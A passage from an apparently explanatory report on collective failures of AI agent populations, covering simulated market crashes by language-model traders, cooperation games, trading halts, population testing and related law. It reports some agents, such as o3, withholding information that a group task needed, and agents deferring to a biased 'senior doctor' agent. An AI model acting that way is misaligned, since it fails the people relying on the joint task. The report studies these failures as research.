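Training also gave the models some protection. Wang and Saxena showed them a false tweet about explosions at the White House, which hackers posted from the Associated Press's account in 2013. Luna almost always held its shares, and usually replied that the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, but in 96% when the researchers changed the name to "the President". It had apparently recognized the original hoax from its training rather than judged whether the report was believable.

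A prompt can change these tendencies without any training. When the researchers told some agents to act as momentum traders, who follow price trends, even Luna's agents began selling when prices fell. The smaller sell program, which had caused no crashes with the standard prompt, caused one in every run with a population of 400 Luna agents with five different personas.

So the tendency to sell when prices fall came from training, but a person could have written it into a prompt or a simple rule. The crash required both this tendency and too few buyers. With twice as many value traders, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the smaller program's fall only from 1.3% to 2.2%. With the usual number of value traders, 400 Luna agents did not deepen it at all. Similarly, the robots' extra jams required both learning and a single door.

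### Cooperation that ignores the stakes

A model that can see the full history may still not adapt to what matters. Huynh, Pham and colleagues tested this with a six-player game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026). Each player starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 of them into a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, there is a probability p that the players lose everything they have kept.

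If each player pays an equal share of the target, which is 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, or 40 × (1 − p) on average. The two plans are equally good when p is 50%. Paying nothing leaves each player with an average of 36 units when the risk is 10%, so the group should not pay, but only 4 when the risk is 90%, so the group should pay.

Four of the five models paid about 20 units each at every risk above zero, while Grok 4.20 paid far more than its share. Four of the five models also paid when the risk was zero and the money could achieve nothing. The table shows the results after the researchers reworded the prompt and added that only the player's own final payoff mattered.

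| Average units paid | Standard prompt, no risk | Goal stated, no risk | Goal stated, 10% risk | Goal stated, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Only Luna then changed from paying little at low risk to paying the full share at high risk. The others may still have understood the game. Claude, Gemini and Luna mostly answered correctly when the researchers asked separately which plan earned more, yet they kept paying the same amount under the standard prompt. Extreme caution could explain paying at a 10% risk, but not paying when there is no risk.

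The models adapted in context to their partners but hardly at all to the level of risk. When five scripted partners always paid 4 units, Luna paid only 4.5 units over the whole game, and Gemini and Claude mostly stopped paying once the pool was full. For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour explained most of the variation in what the model paid, and the level of risk explained almost none.

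The worst group failures came from a habit that Qwen didn't change. It usually paid 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, whether or not the group needed the money. Six equal shares add up to exactly the target of 120 units, so one missing payment is enough to make the group fall short. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. A little more adaptation would have prevented the failures in these games.

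### A crowded bar and a senior doctor

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had language models play a small version of the El Farol game. In their main comparison, four agents decided each round whether to go to a bar with room for two. The agents knew both numbers, unlike the adaptive agents in Johnson's small-model experiment. They also saw attendance over the last five to ten rounds and whether their own choices had succeeded.

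The bar was too full in 72.5% of rounds with larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in 53.8% with smaller ones. If all four agents had decided by tossing a coin, three or more would have gone in 5 of the 16 possible outcomes, or 31.25% of rounds on average.

Mori and Johnson suggest that the models reason alike and therefore move together. If each agent goes with probability p and the choices of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the variance of attendance among N agents is

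N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

With four agents and a correlation of 0.2, the variance in attendance is 60% higher than with independent choices. But the agents may simply have gone too often. Four independent agents that each went 74% of the time would overfill the bar in about 72% of rounds. In separate runs with three agents that shared a personality prompt, the researchers measured correlations close to zero even when the bar was full most of the time.

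If the agents had learned from their results, they should have gone less often. Against three others that each go 74% of the time, an agent wins about 17% of rounds by going and 41% by staying home. Yet none of the groups of agents that Mori and Johnson identified settled near the coin-flip policy, even in runs of 100 rounds. This suggests the models did not make good use of the feedback in their prompts.

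The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak, because the runs also differed in how the experiment added randomness and in the personality prompts. When three large models competed for one place, the bar was too full in 25% of rounds if the prompts told them to be cautious and in 89% if the prompts told them to be optimistic.

Huang and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment in which only the prompt changed and no agent had a chance to learn. Five agents worked on a medical treatment plan, each speaking once in turn. The second proposed the plan that followed clinical guidelines. The third played a senior doctor, and its prompt made it favour a worse plan. The fourth checked for errors, and the fifth wrote the final plan.

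In ten runs, the final plan followed the guidelines every time. In ten more, the researchers told the last two agents that the other agent, a doctor, was highly experienced, but also that authorities can be wrong. The final plan was the worse one in all ten of those runs. The researchers had written the doctor's bad judgement into its prompt, so that part of the failure was a fault in one agent. But the doctor's judgement did not make the final plan worse until a line in the other agents' prompts led them to defer to it.

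### When a fixed rule does better

In the market, a fixed table failed as often as the live model. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) found a case where a fixed rule removes most of the failure. Ten copies of a model each had tasks that needed four pieces of information, usually held by other agents. Sending information cost nothing, and every agent was instructed in its prompt to maximise the group's total revenue.

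A hand-written program completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. It requested whatever it needed, sent whatever others requested and submitted finished tasks immediately. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161 tasks, OpenAI's o3 completed 34 and GPT-4.1 mini completed 12.

To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% of the program's score when the software answered every request, but only 15% when the software made the requests and o3 answered them. So o3 could do the work but often did not share what it had.

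The hand-written program succeeded under the same rules, so this failure came from how the models responded, not from the structure of the exchange. The failure does not show that the models learned to withhold information while they played, because a fixed rule that never answered requests would also have failed. The models remembered earlier rounds, but the researchers did not compare them with copies that had no memory.

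### From a simulated market to real accounts

Wang and Saxena's market is much simpler than a real one. It has one share, whose value stays at $100 in the main experiments, so every sale below that price counts as a mistake. In a separate test, the company did lose 8% of its value. With 400 agents and no controls, the price fell about 10% below the new value, so the agents also overreacted to true news.

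Most of the model's other simplifications make a crash more likely. All the agents own the same share, they cannot check headlines, and no outside investors bring in extra money when the price drops. Real traders would be slow to buy in some crashes and quick in others, but the model's value traders cannot represent both.

The basic result held in all 15 versions of the market that the researchers tried. In each one, DeepSeek agents deepened the fall caused by the larger program by at least 3.5 percentage points. The agents also still responded to headlines under a more realistic prompt, in which analysts summarised the news and a risk manager urged caution. This is good evidence that memoryless agents with these responses can crash a thin market, but it does not show how often real agents would.

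The number of agents needed to crash the price grows with the size of the market. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents crashed the price in every run. By September 2026, the brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents, so 1,500 would be about 1% of them. But the comparison assumes those 1,500 accounts all hold the same stock, respond like the same model and sell everything at once.

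Little public evidence shows whether real agents meet those conditions. Wang and Saxena examined the code of seven published trading systems, and none could send an order to a broker without further work. Companies that sell such agents may have added limits that the published designs lack, or given the agents memories that change how they respond. Brokers' records could show how many accounts sell the same stock within a few minutes of the same headline, and whether those accounts react differently the second time.

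## Do the remedies depend on whether the agents learn?

The order freeze that worked best in Wang and Saxena's simulated market did not change the language models. It would have blocked orders from a hand-written program just as well. But none of the 15 trading-agent papers they rated described a halt that bypasses the language model.

To prevent a collective failure, a designer can change the agents, for example by training two robots together, or change the rules under which they interact, for example by adding a door. New rules apply to every agent, including those that belong to other people, but agents may respond in ways that make the rules less effective.

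### When agents respond to the remedy

The table compares how some remedies from earlier sections would work with two sorts of agent.

| Remedy | Agents with fixed rules | Agents that adapt to their own advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Random waits before a retry | Requests spread out | A program gains by retrying before the others |
| Reserved space at a crossing | Each car books what it needs | A car gains by booking early or booking extra space |
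| Tolls | Work only if the rule counts a toll as a cost | Work if the toll reduces what the agent learns to maximise |
| A cap on prices | Stops a spiral | Stops a spiral, but sellers may learn to charge the cap |
| A retry limit that the server enforces | Limits the load | Limits the load |

The right-hand column follows from the agents' incentives, and most of it has little experimental support. The server's retry limit still works because a program cannot control whether the server accepts its request. Tolls, by contrast, work only if agents respond to them. A charge on each trade would not have slowed the sell program of May 2010, which ignored prices.

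Adding capacity can also help less than expected. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents received correct evidence about a resource but left some of it unused. The paper distinguishes between discovering a change, acting on the evidence and dividing the places among the agents. Dividing the places is hard when all the agents see the same information and choose independently. If eight agents know that there are four places, and each goes with a probability of 50%, exactly four go in only 27% of rounds.

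### How trading halts work

Trading halts are a good test of whether a rule still works once agents adapt to it, because American exchanges have had them since 1988 and traders know exactly when they apply. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and the industry's own regulator, FINRA, describes the current system. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all trading in American shares stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The first two thresholds do not apply from 3:25 p.m. onwards.

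The exchanges have raised and then lowered these thresholds. In October 1997 a fall of about 4.5% in the Dow set off the first halt, and a fall of about 7% then closed the market early. The exchanges decided that the thresholds were too low and raised the first one to 10%. In the crash of May 2010 the market fell about 9%, which was not enough to trigger a halt, so they lowered the first threshold to 7%.

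Individual shares have their own price bands around a recent average, like those in Wang and Saxena's simulation. Each trading pause lasts five minutes and ends with an auction (Jacobs Levy Center, 2023). Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses fell by more than 75% after the exchanges changed how they set the day's first reference price for shares that had not traded in the opening auction.

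### Halts among traders that ignore them

Mizuta and Yagi (2023), in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, tested trading halts on 1,000 simulated traders. Each trader follows fixed rules, giving constant weights to the share's underlying value, the recent price trend and random noise. The share starts at about 10,000. For a while, 15% of orders turn into mistaken sales at whatever price is available, and the falling price then triggers stop-loss orders.

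The exchange halts trading if the price has fallen by more than a set amount over the past 10,000 time steps. The table shows how far the price fell on average.

| Fall that triggers a halt | Average deepest fall |
|---|---|
| 100 | 315 |
| 200 | 614 |
| 500 | 1,061 |
| 1,000 | 2,054 |

The mistaken sales lowered the price by roughly 520 every 10,000 steps, so a threshold of 1,000 had no effect. A halt's threshold has to suit the speed of the crash. The exchange pause in Wang and Saxena's market failed for a related reason, because the average price fell along with the current price.

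Mizuta and Yagi's model is favourable to halts in two ways. The mistaken orders and the stop-loss selling both end at set times, and time keeps passing during a halt, so much of both is over when trading resumes. The traders' rules also don't account for halts, so no trader can rush to sell before one begins.

### The magnet effect

Real traders can rush. Suppose a trader has to sell within the hour. Waiting a few minutes would gain $100 on average if trading continues but cost $500 if it halts. If q is the probability of a halt, waiting is worth

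100 × (1 − q) − 500 × q = 100 − 600q

This becomes negative once q exceeds one in six. The trader then sells immediately, which moves the price closer to the threshold and raises q for everyone else. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) mathematically models a market with and without a trading halt. In the model, prices become much more volatile as the market nears the threshold that triggers a halt, which makes a halt more likely. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* gives Chen's explanation, which is that a halt forces investors to keep their shares for a time, whatever the news, so they want to own fewer shares when it starts. The price has to drop until other people are willing to buy the shares they no longer want.

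Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in trades of E-Mini futures between 2013 and 2020. Volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached the threshold, and volatility rose faster as the market got closer. But markets often become more volatile as they fall, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise the threshold caused.

In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide halt with a threshold of 5%. It was triggered on two of the first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. This fits the magnet effect, but Chen points out that Chinese shares are normally more volatile than American ones, so a 5% threshold was low.

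Theory does not settle whether trading halts help. In the model in *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024), traders may sell merely because they fear that buyers will be scarce later, and a well-chosen halt prevents this. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes the evidence as mixed, partly because market-wide halts are so rare.

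The magnet effect does not require learning. The investors in Chen and colleagues' model know the halt rule and plan around it, and a programmer could give a program the fixed instruction "sell everything if the index is down 6%". A program that learned only from experience would have had trouble discovering this strategy, since American market-wide halts occurred on only five days between 1988 and 2020. Pauses in single shares are much more common and would give it more to learn from.

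### Four halts in March 2020

Four of those five days were in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market and found no magnet effect at the 7% and 13% thresholds. It noted that on all four days the index fell further after the halt, to between 8% and 12.2% below the previous close, so prices did not seem tied to either threshold.

This argument is weak because the magnet effect concerns how traders behave before a halt. The lows came after the halts, when the 7% threshold no longer applied for the rest of the day. The index approached the 13% threshold without crossing it on only one of the four days.

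Other researchers looked at trading just before the halts and reached different conclusions. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought prices had fallen faster as they neared the threshold. WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading at that point. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the market's opening, one after a single second, so there was little trading to study.

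The evidence about what happened after the halts is better. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed, but people bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. Chen told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of breaking down and would probably have been fine without the halts.

### Pauses in single shares

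Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, studied 1,513 pauses on the Nasdaq exchange from June 2010 to June 2014. They compared these with similar price swings from before the exchange had pauses. Volatility was higher before a pause and for up to half an hour after it, as the magnet effect predicts. But traders became more willing to buy into a fall or sell into a rise, apparently because the pause limited their risk, so price trends tended to break. Some traders' adaptation made the rule work better, although the rule also made prices more volatile.

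Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, reached a more favourable result for the 500 largest companies on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. Tokyo sets its price limits in yen instead of percentages. If the limit were 30 yen for every share priced between 1,000 and 2,000 yen, a 1,000-yen share would have to move by 3% to cause a pause, but a 2,000-yen share only by 1.5%. The same percentage move can therefore pause trading in one share but not in another, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the pause from that of the price swing.

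Trading pauses in Tokyo lowered later volatility and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. The benefit was smaller for volatile shares that had recently lost value, especially when the whole market was falling, when calming would be most useful.

Traders in Tokyo expected pauses throughout, so Kasahara and Yamada measured the effect of an actual pause on traders who had already adjusted to the rule. Hautsch and Horvath's comparison also includes the effect of that adjustment. A pause could calm trading even if the prospect of one unsettles it. Kasahara and Yamada add that other changes between the Nasdaq periods, such as more high-frequency trading, could have affected Hautsch and Horvath's result.

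### Better rules or a better model?

With language-model agents, one can also switch to a stronger model. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, August 2026) varied the model and the rules separately. By an institution, Han means rules about who sees what, which reports the group accepts, how it updates its shared record and how the final decision-maker sees that record.

To check that a rule helps for the intended reason, Han also ran a broken version, which has the same steps but no useful signal. The measure is

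effect of the rule = gain from the working version − gain from the broken version

For example, if labels showing which agent is an expert raise accuracy by 40 points and scrambled labels raise it by 10, the effect is 30 points.

In one task, a group had to use 16 clue cards to find the right answer among 12. Each worker, a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters, copied its cards into a shared table. Each copy was checked against the original before it was added.

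| Workers | Cards each | Decisive clues in the table | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 36% | 26% |
| 3 | 4 | 76% | 96% |
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% |

With the checked table, the small models beat Llama models almost nine times their size by 58 percentage points, using the same number of calls. In another task, several reports repeated the same misleading clue. Voting did not correct the error, but checking each report against the record put the small models 68 points ahead of the large ones.

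Stronger models sometimes did as well without the rules. Han gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 three tasks in which the rules organised information that the models could also work out from the raw records. The working rules helped Claude no more than the broken ones did, but they helped Gemini somewhat and DeepSeek a lot. Each model had only ten paired trials per task, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the general point.

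One experiment bears directly on adaptation because its simulated reporters could lie for private gain and adjusted to the consequences. Inspecting 10% of reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, more than giving the reporters better information did. Penalties of any size had no effect when inspectors could not recognise a false report. Live language models never lied in 2,400 decisions, so the evidence that inspections deter lying comes only from the simulated reporters.

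Most of Han's tasks involve pooling information, so they are weak evidence about market crashes and jams at doors, where sharing a table of information doesn't add buyers or a second door.

### Testing a population

Single-agent tests miss collective failures because the tester sets the conditions that other agents would normally create. Suppose an engineer had tested bordeebook's pricing program against a competitor whose price stayed at $100. The program would have charged $127 every day and passed. Prices spiral only if the competitor also changes its price in response to bordeebook's. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) argues more generally that results for single agents usually cannot predict deadlocks, delays or conflicts between agents.

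A population test should therefore connect the agents and vary how they interact. Huang and colleagues kept each agent's role, prompt and goal the same while changing factors such as which agents could talk to each other, so that any difference in the results came from the interaction.

The number of agents is an obvious thing to vary. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) gives a mathematical model in which a small population of agents shrinks while a larger population of the same agents grows. A laboratory that tested only the small population would wrongly conclude that the agents could not spread. The paper recommends increasing the population gradually and measuring what it can do at each size.

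Timing includes the order in which agents act. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), reordering the agents alone moved the approval rates of a group of small Llama models across a range of 59 percentage points. Five agents can act in 120 orders, and a test that uses only one order could easily miss this variation.

Testers should vary how similar the agents are, but should not assume that a mixed group is safe. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* that agents became more alike as they interacted, and that mixing different models did not reduce the resulting risks. In a simulated hiring process, biased agents continued to influence the group long after the researchers had removed them. Testers should therefore also remove agents partway through a test.

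Capacity matters relative to the number of agents, and Johnson notes that this ratio is known before the agents are deployed. Delay needs its own range of settings, because route advice that works with current travel times can cause swings when the times are old.

Such tests quickly become large. Five variables with four settings each give 1,024 combinations, or 20,480 runs if each combination runs 20 times. Detecting rare failures can take even more runs, because the true crash rate could still be about 1% after 300 runs without a crash. The results also stop applying when a policy changes, which happens with each new release of a frozen model but can happen at any time with a learning agent.

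### When the other agents belong to someone else

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends simulations and staged trials for a single organisation that controls all its agents. Reid and colleagues' 2026 framework extends to agents from several organisations that share rules, and to agents on the open internet, where no one is in charge. In each of these settings, a company can control less of what its agents encounter than in the one before.

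A company that does not know its competitors' programs can test its own against stand-ins, such as a program that undercuts, one that matches prices, one that acts at random and a copy of its own. These tests would catch a simple price spiral, but they cannot show how often the company will meet each kind of program or how a learning competitor will respond.

An exchange is in a better position because all its traders already connect to it. American exchanges and FINRA test the market-wide halt four times a year, and trading firms can take part. These tests check whether firms receive the halt messages and can resume trading. Similar tests could show whether the firms' programs together crash a simulated market, though firms would have to trust the exchange with information about how their programs behave.

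### Does the law depend on learning?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. An AI system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" but does not have to, so a frozen policy counts. The Act's introduction excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. The definition therefore depends much more on where a policy came from than on whether it changes in use.

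The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 also exclude basic data processing and classical heuristics. Their example is a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions with a hand-written formula. Planners are harder to classify, because the Act includes some systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the Act's obligations for high-risk systems, but it did not propose changing the definition.

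Financial rules apply to trading algorithms whether or not they learn. The EU's main law on securities markets, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement. Firms must test their algorithms and set limits on orders, and exchanges must be able to halt trading. In the United States, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to block orders that are clearly mistaken or exceed set financial limits. The SEC fined Knight Capital $12 million in 2013 for violating the rule. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), an evaluation of compliance controls for autonomous trading agents, cites both Rule 15c3-5 and an EU regulation on the ratio of unfilled orders to trades.

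Recent state laws on pricing also cover fixed formulas. A California law in force since January 2026 defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more parties that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. It forbids using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing someone to adopt its recommended price. New York has banned landlords from setting rents with software that pools information from several owners. Both laws focus on shared tools, so they do not cover two sellers whose separate programs push prices up. California's law would probably not cover Brown and MacKay's "coercion" either, since the fast firm pressures its competitor through its own prices.

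The table shows how these laws would apply to some of the failures if they happened where the laws are in force.

| Failure | EU AI Act | Trading or pricing rules |
|---|---|---|
| The sell program of May 2010 | Outside the definition | Trading rules apply |
| Language-model traders | Inside, but trading is not on the list of high-risk uses | Trading rules apply |
| The book-price spiral | Outside the definition | No shared tool, so California's law does not apply |
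| Two separate Q-learning sellers | Inside, but retail pricing is not on the list | No shared tool, so California's law does not apply |
| Amazon's conflicting Enactors | Outside the definition | None of these rules apply |

Even the trading rules mostly check one firm or one customer at a time. If 400 customers' agents each sold 300 shares at once, as in Wang and Saxena's market, every order would probably pass a broker's limits. A trading halt, by contrast, responds to the orders' combined effect on the price.
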